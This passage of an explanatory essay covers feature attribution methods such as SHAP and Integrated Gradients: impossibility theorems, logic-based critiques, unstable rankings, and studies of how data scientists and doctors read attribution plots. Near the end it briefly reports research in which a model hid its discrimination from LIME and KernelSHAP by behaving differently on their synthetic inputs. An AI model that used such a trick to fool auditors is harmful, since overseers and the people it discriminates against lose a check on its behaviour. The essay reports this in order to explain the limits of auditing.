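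Models can also behave identically near the input and have different contributions. Suppose a model returns x from 0 upwards and a constant c below 0. Its average output is (c + ½)/2, so the contribution at x = 0.5 is ¼ − c/2:

| Output below 0 | Average output | Contribution at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | −1 |

All four models give the same output between 0 and 1, but we can give the contribution any value by changing the output elsewhere. In the third row, the contribution is zero, although the output rises as fast as x does.

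### A theorem about guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022, later published in PNAS) proves that the same thing can happen in models with many features. Its main theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the contribution it would have if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and marginal SHAP have both properties, but conditional SHAP can violate linearity when features are correlated.

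The theorem also requires a class of models rich enough to include, for any behaviour near the input, models that behave that way nearby and consist of two linear pieces further away. Neural networks with ReLUs can meet this requirement even at a moderate size. The baseline must also include values outside the neighbourhood of the input, as a black image normally does.

Suppose someone has to decide, from the contributions alone, whether the output rises or falls as one feature increases near the input. They can use any decision rule, including one that takes account of the input and the baseline or tosses a coin. Let A be the lowest probability, over all the rising models, that the rule answers "rising". Let B be the lowest probability, over all the falling models, that it answers "falling". Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

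A + B ≤ 1

Statisticians call A the specificity and B the sensitivity of the test. This sensitivity is different from the sensitivity of an output to a feature. Tossing a coin gives a total of ½ + ½ = 1, and always answering "rising" gives 1 + 0 = 1. Both rules ignore the model, so "no better than random guessing" means that no rule can guarantee a total above 1.

The proof generalizes the example with the constant c:

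1. Build one rising model and one falling model that each depend only on the feature in question. By linearity and completeness, every other feature has a contribution of zero, and this feature's contribution is the prediction minus the average output.
2. Adjust each model's output far from the input until its average gives the contribution we want. Choose the same contribution for both models.
3. Any rule that uses only the contributions must now treat the two models alike. If it answers "rising" with probability p, it is right about the rising model with probability p and about the falling model with probability 1 − p. The two probabilities add up to 1, so A + B can't be higher.

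The same argument applies to other questions about behaviour near the input, such as whether the output depends on the feature there at all. Looking at a smaller neighbourhood doesn't help, because the contribution still depends on the output far away. The plain gradient doesn't have this problem, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can always detect whether the output responds noticeably to a small enough change.

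A study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials has been criticized for taking Shapley values near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it requires features with more than a few possible values and a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't. But the criticism still applies, because a Shapley value of zero can be the average of large effects that cancel out.

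### Possible failures and frequent failures

One awkward pair of models is enough to prove the theorem, so the theorem doesn't show how often attributions mislead people about models trained in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that real data or the training procedure might add structure that makes attributions more informative.

They therefore also averaged over models. For functions of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal, they compared the sign of the contribution at x = 1 with the sign of the slope there. They state that the signs differ for between a quarter and a half of these functions, but this seems to need an extra condition on the baseline. Even in this simple family, the error rate depends mostly on how the baseline relates to the input. When n is 2, the signs differ for 31% of the functions if the baseline is equally likely to be −0.9 or 0.9,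 but for only about 1% if it is always 0.9. Both baselines meet the printed condition that the average of xⁿ lies between ½ and 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and explained 20 test cases. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction, and recorded whether increases or decreases gave the higher output and whether the output varied unusually strongly. They tried to predict both results from the contributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

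The results for direction partly reflect how the researchers read the contributions. They took a contribution above a threshold to mean that increasing the feature would raise the output. But the sign of a contribution also depends on whether the feature's value is above or below average. If values are spread evenly around the average, their rule is no better than guessing, even for a linear model.

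This may also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did worse with the average as its baseline than with each feature's minimum. No value is below the minimum, so with that baseline the attribution's sign is always right in a linear model. The objection doesn't apply to the theorem, which covers any rule, including one that divides by the distance from the baseline. The experiments still show what happens when people use the simple rule, and Bilodeau and colleagues cite published work that uses it.

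Another reply is that contributions were never meant to answer these questions. In the opening example, 0.5 is the correct answer for both models if we ask how far the prediction is above average and which feature accounts for the difference. On this view, the theorem restates the difference between a contribution and a sensitivity, and proves that sensitivities can't in general be inferred from contributions. That seems right to me as a defence of the mathematics, but it also means that contributions can't reliably tell people what they could change, which is one of the main reasons people want explanations.

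### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs when someone has a specific question. An applicant who wonders whether a lower debt would help needs only the model's prediction with the lower debt, and can find that without dividing the current prediction among the features.

They also calculate how many runs it takes to check whether a feature has any effect within a given range. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does, and we want to detect an effect of at least 0.01 while the feature moves over a range of 0.05. The effect takes a distance of at least 0.01 to fade to zero on each side of its peak, so unless the peak is near the edge of the range, the output differs from its original value over at least 0.02 of the 0.05, or 40%. A run at a random point misses this stretch with a probability of at most 0.6. Five runs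 all miss it with a probability of at most 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08, so they detect the effect at least 92% of the time. If the feature has no effect, the runs never detect one.

The number of runs needed rises quickly when several features can change together. For ten features and the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%. They present this as a method that always works rather than an efficient one. The method also needs a limit on how fast the output can change, which may be hard to establish for a large network.

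### A decisive feature with a score of zero

The logic-based critics of SHAP start from a different question, which features are enough to settle a prediction. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, work through a small classifier that Marques-Silva and Huang had published earlier. We can read it as a college's prediction of how many activities a student takes part in:

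| Student | Predicted activities |
|---|---|
| Any honours student | 1 |
| Other arts student, from a city | 7 |
| Other arts student, not from a city | 4 |
| Any other student of sciences or humanities | 0 |

The student to explain is an honours student of sciences from a city, so the prediction is 1. If all twelve combinations of the features are equally likely, the average prediction is 17/12, or about 1.42. These are the averages when we know only some of the facts about her:

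| Known | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.42 |
| City | 1.67 |
| Sciences | 0.50 |
| City and sciences | 0.50 |
| Honours, with or without the others | 1.00 |

Learning that she is an honours student lowers the average if we don't yet know her subject and raises it if we do. These changes cancel over all the orders, so honours gets a SHAP value of 0. Coming from a city gets +1/12 and studying sciences gets −1/2.

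Yet honours status alone guarantees the prediction of 1. Létoffé and colleagues make this precise with sufficient sets. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. Here the only minimal sufficient set is {honours}, so the city and the subject are irrelevant.

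A decision can have several minimal sufficient sets. If a lender approves anyone with a high income or a guarantor, an applicant with both has two such sets, {income} and {guarantor}. Both features are relevant, although removing either one alone would not change the decision.

The SHAP values correctly describe why this student's prediction is 5/12 below average. Non-honours science students have a prediction of 0, so her subject lowers the expected prediction until we know she is an honours student. "Irrelevant" has a narrow meaning here, since the model does use the subject for other students. A defender of SHAP can say that its values describe what moves her prediction away from the average, while the critics are asking what determines the prediction.

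This defence is harder to maintain if someone uses the values to rank features by importance. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, point out that earlier work on Shapley explanations took a value of zero to mean that a feature contributed nothing. A college adviser who read the zero that way would overlook the only fact about this student that matters to the prediction.

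*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) acknowledges that people could regard such classifiers as somewhat artificial. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) describes a simpler family of models that helps to judge this objection. Each model has two yes-or-no features, x₁ and x₂, and returns 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it returns 1 + 2α if x₂ = 1 and 1 − 6α if x₂ = 0. For the input (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees the prediction, but x₁ has a SHAP value of 0 and x₂ has a SHAP value of α.

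SHAP can rank the features in the wrong order even without the particular proportions that produce an exact zero. Suppose the outputs for x₁ = 0 are 1 + a and 1 + b. The SHAP values are −(3a + b)/8 for x₁ and (a − b)/8 for x₂. The irrelevant feature has the larger absolute value whenever a and b have opposite signs and b is further from zero. If we drew a and b independently from the same distribution, symmetric around zero, this would happen in a quarter of the models. Real models aren't random draws, so this fraction doesn't estimate how often SHAP misranks features in practice, but it shows that the failure doesn't require specially chosen outputs.

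### Scores based on sufficient sets

Létoffé and colleagues blame these results on the value function rather than the Shapley value. In their 2025 paper, they propose replacements that depend only on whether the output stays the same, not on its size.

The simplest change is to explain a new model that returns 1 if the original prediction stays the same and 0 if it changes. For the student, honours then gets +0.5 and the other features get zero. This version, called sSHAP, runs on the existing SHAP software with almost no extra computation. Létoffé and colleagues tested it on every possible input to six small decision trees, 112 cases in all. SHAP gave an irrelevant feature a larger absolute value than a relevant one in 43 cases, and sSHAP never did. The trees came from earlier work on SHAP's failures, so the 43 cases don't indicate a typical rate. They warn that sSHAP can still fail, because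 ordinary SHAP values can mislead even for models that return only 0 or 1.

Their stricter value function is

v(S) = 1 if S is a sufficient set, and 0 otherwise

A feature's Shapley value is now the share of orders in which adding it completes a sufficient set. Adding the student's honours status completes a sufficient set in every order, so its score is 1. In general, the scores are never negative and add up to 1, and a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The scores correspond to the Shapley-Shubik index, which measures voting power when a coalition of voters either wins or loses.

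Unlike ordinary SHAP values, these scores don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction, don't divide the difference between the prediction and the base value among the features, and don't distinguish a large effect from a tiny one. Suppose f = 100x₁ + x₂, where both features are 0 or 1, and the input is (1, 1). Both features are necessary to guarantee an output of exactly 101, so each gets ½, while their ordinary SHAP values are 50 and 0.5. If we treat outputs within 1 of each other as the same, the scores change to 1 and 0.

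Someone therefore has to decide how close two outputs must be to count as the same. Létoffé and colleagues illustrate their method with the two-feature model above, with α set to ¼, which gives outputs of 1, 1½ and −½. They say they allow a difference of 0.5, but then 1½ would count as the same as 1, fixing x₂ at 1 would be sufficient, and the feature they call irrelevant would be relevant. Their conclusion holds with a smaller tolerance.

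The strict scores are also hard to compute. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing them is NP-hard even for some kinds of logical circuit for which ordinary SHAP values are quick to calculate. No known algorithm solves an NP-hard problem quickly in every case.

nuSHAP, a tool from the same group, estimates such scores. One way to make the problem easier is to test sufficiency only on a sample of inputs. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, a talk about the move from SHAP to nuSHAP, explains this with seven rows:

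| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To explain the last row, we look for sets of features on which no row with a prediction of 0 matches it. The minimal sets are {x₁} and {x₂, x₄}. The strict scores are ⅔ for x₁, ⅙ each for x₂ and x₄, and 0 for x₃. The number of rows limits the number of ways to change the prediction, so an algorithm can find them all quickly.

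But every prediction in the table equals x₁, so the model may ignore the other features. {x₂, x₄} looks sufficient only because no other row has both values. One extra row with x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, x₄ = 1 and a prediction of 0 would rule this set out. The guarantee covers only the sample, and with many features even a large sample leaves most combinations untested. A sample-based score can therefore again credit a feature that the model never uses. Conditional Shapley values have a similar problem with sparse data.

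To learn what guarantees a prediction, I would rather see the minimal sufficient sets. "Every honours student gets this prediction" is easier to understand than a score of 1, and it doesn't require computing a Shapley value.

### Rankings that depend on the training run

All the failures so far concern the explanation of one fixed model. *The Attribution Impossibility*, whose breast cancer experiment showed two nearly identical features swapping places between trained models, asks what a ranking can tell us when many models predict equally well. The paper proves that no ranking of correlated features can have all three of these properties:

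- It is faithful, so it matches each model's own order of importance.
- It is stable, so it stays the same when we retrain the model.
- It is complete, so it puts every pair of features in order and allows no ties. This has nothing to do with contributions adding up to the prediction.

The proof assumes the Rashomon property, which here means that for two features in a correlated group, some equally good models rank them in opposite orders. A faithful ranking matches each model's order, so it differs between these models. A stable ranking must be the same for both, and a complete ranking can't contain ties, so no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. The argument is only four lines long and relies almost entirely on the assumption.

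The authors checked their results with Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The project contains 305 theorems and lemmas, but only 80 have proofs of several steps. The main theorem needs no axiom beyond the Rashomon property. Other results depend on some of 16 axioms, some of them about training. One axiom is that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the trees split on it. Under these axioms, boosted trees overstate the importance of the feature they happen to use first by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. The factor is about 1.3 for a correlation of 0.5 and 5.3 for 0.9. The paper then adjusts the formula to fit its experiments.

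Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the axioms, but not that real software satisfies those axioms. The formal work exposed two contradictions in an earlier set of axioms, but it can't prevent mistakes in the surrounding text. For example, the paper states that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but their theorem is about methods that have both.

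Evidence that the assumption often holds has to come from data. Researchers surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. They consider this a lower bound, because their test would often have missed moderate instability.

Their remedy, DASH, trains many models and averages each feature's importance. For a pair of features, the number of models needed is about

2.71 × σ²/Δ²

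where Δ is the average gap in importance between the two features and σ is the standard deviation of that gap from model to model. If σ is twice Δ, 11 models are enough. If it is ten times Δ, we need 271. If the features are equally important on average, Δ is zero and no number of models can separate them, so DASH reports a tie.

The theorem doesn't settle whether stability is worth having, which depends on what the explanation is for. A researcher who wants to know which measurements predict cancer should prefer the average and accept the ties, because the order in one model may be due to chance in training. A lender that uses one model has to give reasons based on that model's scoring, and averaging over 24 others could lead it to cite a feature that hardly affected the applicant's score. Even when retraining can reverse the lender's reasons, each set may still be accurate for the model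 that produced it. The paper describes such reasons as a coin flip, but the chance lies in which model the lender happened to train.

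## Bar plots in front of doctors and data scientists

People usually see attributions in a plot, often one drawn by the SHAP software. They have to read the plot correctly before it can help them make a decision. Researchers have tested how well data scientists and doctors do this.

### Plots of one prediction

For the loan applicant in the first example, missed payments (+0.15), debt (+0.08) and ten years in the same job (−0.03) took the prediction from a base value of 0.10 to 0.30. Three common plots show these numbers in different ways:

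- In a signed bar plot, every bar starts at zero. Positive contributions extend to the right and negative ones to the left, usually with the longest bar at the top. The sizes are easy to compare, but the plot may leave out the base value and the prediction.
- In a waterfall plot, each bar starts where the previous one ended. Read from the bottom, this one goes from 0.10 down to 0.07, up to 0.15 and up to 0.30.
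- In a force plot, all the bars lie on one line. The positive ones run from 0.07 up to 0.30, the negative one runs from 0.33 back to 0.30, and they meet at the prediction.

The software sorts the bars in a waterfall plot by size, not by the order in which the model used the features, even though the plot looks like a sequence of events. The intermediate levels, 0.07 and 0.15, depend on this sorting, and the model might not predict either of them for this applicant with some features absent.

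The units also matter. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, designed a display for doctors who may never have used log-odds. Their system, Prescience, predicts whether a patient's blood oxygen will fall to 92% or lower in the next five minutes. In one example, a high body mass index multiplies the odds by 1.9, shallow breaths by 1.4, a normal pulse by 0.75 and everything else by 1.2:

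1.9 × 1.4 × 0.75 × 1.2 ≈ 2.4

So the patient's odds are 2.4 times the typical odds. In log-odds, the same contributions are 0.64, 0.34, −0.29 and 0.18, which add up to 0.87, and e^0.87 is about 2.4. The two versions contain the same information, but "1.9 times the odds" needs much less explanation than "+0.64".

### Plots of many predictions

A beeswarm plot has a row for each feature, with a dot in each row for every case. The dot's horizontal position is the feature's contribution in that case, and its colour shows the feature's value, from blue for low to red for high. *Explaining ML predictions with SHAP* (Basu, 2025) includes one for a model that predicts whether a bank's customers will open a term deposit. High account balances tended to raise the prediction, while frequent calls during the current campaign lowered it. The plot shows only how the model responds to these features, although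 Basu describes the patterns as facts about customers.

Categories such as job or marital status have no high or low values, so their dots in a beeswarm plot are grey. How the bank contacted each customer was the most important feature in Basu's plot, but the beeswarm couldn't show which kind of contact raised the prediction. A dependence plot, which puts the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its contribution on the vertical axis, showed that contact by mobile phone raised the prediction compared with contact by other telephones.

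For a linear model, the dots in a dependence plot form a straight line. Its slope is the feature's weight, and it crosses zero at the feature's average value. If cases with the same feature value have different contributions, an interaction is usually the cause. In the sickness example, with a healthy patient as the baseline, a fever contributes +5 on its own but only +1 when the patient also has a cough, so the dots for feverish patients would appear at two heights.

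The simplest summary of many predictions is a global bar plot, in which each bar is the average absolute contribution of one feature. It hides how a feature's importance varies between cases, as well as the signs:

| | Size of the contribution | Mean absolute value | Root mean square | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.1 in every case | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Feature B | 10 in 1% of cases, 0 in the rest | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

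Features A and B get bars of equal length. But B could decide the outcome for one person in a hundred, while A matters only to people who are already very close to a threshold. The root mean square gives more weight to large contributions, so it would make B's bar ten times as long as A's. A beeswarm plot would show the difference, with a few of B's dots far from the rest. Many of the medical measurements in the mortality model had rare but large effects like B's, so a global bar plot would summarize the model poorly.

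### Data scientists and the 38-year-olds

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether explanation tools help data scientists find problems in a model. They planted several common problems in US census data from 1994, which record whether people earned more than $50,000. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might fill in missing values. The model then predicted unusually high incomes for 38-year-olds.

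Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and the model. Five used SHAP plots. The other six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve for each feature, so people can read it directly, much like a scorecard. All of them had a printed tutorial. Kaur and colleagues counted a problem as found if the participant expressed any confusion or suspicion about it:

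| Problem | Found by |
|---|---|
| Ages replaced with 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Three names for the same kind of federal job | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two features, which share its importance | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 used to predict incomes today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few errors to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

Most participants recognized the last two problems, which they could work out largely from experience. They found the four problems in the features only 11 times out of a possible 44. Yet they rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One participant saw the spike at age 38 in the GAM's plot and remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Another, trying to judge the size of contributions in a SHAP force plot, asked, "Am I supposed to have some sort of calipers?"

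Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. They gave about half of them plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. People who saw these plots were less confident that the model was reasonable than people who saw the real ones, but they were just as confident in the explanations and just as willing to deploy the model. Across all the groups, about two-thirds gave the model a high rating for deployment. Few participants could accurately describe what the plots showed.

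People answered questions about the GAM's plots more accurately and with less mental effort than questions about the SHAP plots. The tools explained different models of about equal accuracy. The study had no group without an explanation tool, so it doesn't show whether the plots made people better or worse at finding problems. It does show that people can feel confident about a plot they have misread, although the more experienced data scientists were less easily convinced.

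### Accepting advice and being right

With doctors, studies often measure whether an explanation makes them more likely to follow a model's advice. This isn't the same as making better decisions. Suppose a doctor and a model disagree about 100 patients, and one of them is right each time. The table shows how many more patients the doctor would diagnose correctly by sometimes accepting the model's advice than by always ignoring it:

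| The doctor accepts | Model right in 60 cases | Model right in 30 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of all advice | +8 | −16 |
| 60% of all advice | +12 | −24 |
| 60% of right advice, 20% of wrong advice | +28 | +4 |

In the second row, the doctor follows more advice without getting better at judging it, which helps with the good model and does harm with the bad one. An explanation that works should produce something like the third row, but a study can detect this only if some of the advice is wrong.

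*The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* is a study of how far doctors accept a system's advice in rapid triage. Each of 32 hospital doctors estimated the survival chances of 59 patients, saw the system's estimates and could revise their own. Each doctor saw an explanation for about half of the patients. The researchers calculated the weight of advice, which is how far a doctor moved towards the system's estimate as a share of the gap between them. If a doctor's estimate went from 60% to 66% after the system suggested 80%, the weight would be 0.3. The median weight was 0.35 without an explanation and 0.31 with one, so the explanations didn't make the advice more persuasive. In at least a quarter of the evaluations, the doctor didn't move towards the advice at all.

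*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* also found no significant increase in acceptance when an explanation accompanied the suggestion. The researchers say the suggestion alone may already have persuaded everyone who could be persuaded, or doctors tired from making many decisions may have fallen into a habit of using or ignoring the explanations. Several doctors also thought that the features listed as important made no physiological sense. If they were right, it was good that the explanations didn't persuade them, even though a measure of acceptance would count that as a failure.

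Some results are positive. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that doctors screened for throat infections more accurately when they received advice with explanations. But the study included only cases where the advice was correct, so a doctor who always agreed with it would have scored perfectly. The study shows that such advice can persuade doctors when it is right, but it didn't test whether they could recognize wrong advice.

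### Anaesthesiologists with and without Prescience

Lundberg and colleagues measured accuracy directly. They replayed recorded operations to five anaesthesiologists, who rated the risk of low blood oxygen in 198 cases before surgery and at 523 moments during it. Each doctor had Prescience's prediction and explanation for about half of these tasks and neither of them for the rest. The results are areas under the curve, for which 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking:

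| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any time during the operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| In the next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The improvement is large, and the study is good evidence for the predictions. But no group of doctors saw the prediction alone, so the explanations may have contributed nothing to the improvement. A doctor who ignored the coloured bars and copied the predicted risk would have scored 0.83 and 0.81, better than the doctors did. Lundberg and colleagues observe that when doctors moved away from the system's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right.

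They also estimate that Prescience could help doctors in the United States anticipate 2.4 million more episodes a year. The estimate assumes that doctors now anticipate 15% of episodes, and that the improvement in a replay would also occur in an operating theatre.

### A biased model and its heatmaps

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, isolated the effect of the explanation. They randomly assigned 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see a model's predictions with or without heatmaps (saliency maps laid over the patients' chest X-rays). The participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. Each participant saw two cases without a model, then three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one.

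The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted a high chance of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs, so clinicians had a fair chance to notice that something was wrong.

Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the changes from this in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

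| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, the heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, which is consistent with a small harm, no effect or a useful benefit. Even an improvement of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were without the model. With the standard model, the heatmaps added only 1.5 points, and the confidence intervals with and without heatmaps overlap widely.

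Both differences favour the heatmaps, but neither is strong evidence that heatmaps help clinicians tell good advice from bad. The result may also not apply to bar plots. Clinicians might find it easier to question a long bar labelled "age" than a collarbone coloured on a heatmap, because they wouldn't have to work out what the model had detected there.

Other studies have also found little benefit from adding an explanation to a prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with a prediction and 88.5% when they also had a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map wasn't statistically significant and amounts to about 7 of the 875 readings. The surgeons always did the three stages in the same order, so this gain might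 have come from a third look at the scan. The prescribing study also cites earlier research by others in which explanations failed to protect users from deliberately poor recommendations about psychiatric drugs.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* ran a sharper test. It kept the recommended insulin dose the same but made the explanation wrong by shuffling the contributions among the features, without telling the doctors. If doctors decide equally well with real and shuffled contributions, they probably aren't using the content of the explanation. But the test had only ten cases, too few to detect anything but a large effect.

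Explanations have spread faster than such tests. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026), a review of research up to March 2026, found that SHAP was the dominant explanation method in the field. But it also found that doctors hardly used the prediction models at the bedside, and that the field had no standard way to evaluate explanations.

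### What doctors like

Many studies ask doctors for their opinion instead of measuring their decisions, and the answers are usually favourable. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a SHAP-based report increased their trust in a model that detects irregular heartbeats. The study doesn't show whether they would have trusted the model less when it was wrong.

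The healthcare staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* liked SHAP's bars and colours because they gave a quick overview, though some needed the units explained first. One doctor admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. Many also liked that the explanations agreed with their clinical experience. This is a weak reason for trust, since a model can give weight to all the expected measurements and still make a wrong prediction. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer* calls this danger the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation leads people to trust incorrect advice.

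Preferences may also depend more on the format than on the numbers. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, which removes one feature at a time, among medical students and members of the public. Participants reported understanding and trusting Occlusion-1 more. But when the researchers took format into account, the only remaining difference was between Occlusion-1 as text and SHAP as a chart. Because that comparison varies both the method and the format, it can't show which method people prefer.

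### When methods disagree

A plot usually shows the results of one method, and another might have ranked the features differently. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and others compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

Even a simple model can produce disagreement this large. For the refused credit applicant, changing the baseline from the average to the maximum points moved length of history from last place to first. The correlation between the two rankings is −0.5, although both describe the same scorecard exactly.

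Sarpong and Commey suggest checking a disagreement between two methods in stages. The analyst first checks that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then compares their baselines and value functions, and finally measures each method's approximation error against a longer run. A disagreement should count as substantive only if it remains after these checks. For tabular data, they recommend using the marginal version of TreeSHAP by default and discussing the conditional version when features are closely related.

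People may choose a method simply because it is popular. Several of the data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues observed trusted their tool because it was public and widely used, and one said that SHAP "must be doing something right". Popularity is a reasonable sign that the software works, but it doesn't show whether SHAP's baseline suits the analyst's question.

An analyst who chooses a method after seeing the results could also pick whichever plot makes the model look best. A dishonest developer could go further and build a model that misleads the explanation method. Sarpong and Commey describe research in which a model discriminated on real data but appeared harmless in LIME and KernelSHAP explanations. The model behaved differently on the unrealistic inputs that these methods create, so an auditor who relied on their plots would have missed the discrimination.

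### What to report with a plot

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for anyone who publishes attributions. They illustrate it with a credit-risk model:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Boosted trees, probability of default for one applicant |
| Features, grouping and changes made for display | 14 columns |
| Baseline | 1,000 rows of training data |
| Value function or perturbation distribution | Marginal |
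| Path or coalition strategy | Exact TreeSHAP |
| Axioms satisfied or broken | Completeness, symmetry and consistency, among others |
| Approximation and randomness | None, because the computation is exact |
| Randomization test | Attributions changed when the model was randomized |
| Faithfulness and stability | Infidelity of 0.012 |
| Known problems | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

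Infidelity measures how badly the attributions predict the effect of random changes to the input. The example is short enough to fit under a plot, but its calculation is exact only for the 1,000 rows chosen. A different 1,000 could give different contributions, as repeated runs on credit data have shown. The example also leaves out a measure of stability, which is on the checklist. Repeating the calculation with several sets of rows and reporting the range would address both problems.

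All ten items concern the model and the method, so an explanation could satisfy them all and still mislead the people who use it. The studies of data scientists and doctors suggest some additions. A plot of one prediction should label the base value, the prediction and the units in words its readers know. A global bar plot should come with a beeswarm, or at least with the largest contribution of each feature. Designers should also ask some of the intended readers to explain a plot before relying on it, since people's confidence doesn't reliably indicate how well they understand it.

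To show that explanations improve decisions, researchers need to compare decisions made with explanations to decisions made with the same predictions alone. The study has to include some wrong predictions, and researchers should report people's accuracy and how often they accepted the predictions, separately for right and wrong ones.

Developers can also check in advance whether the bars could help a doctor recognize a wrong prediction. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends comparing the features that contribute most to correct predictions with those that contribute most to incorrect ones, and warns that the two lists may overlap. If the lists are nearly the same, the plot for a wrong prediction will look much like the plot for a right one, and even a doctor who reads it correctly will have little chance of noticing the error.
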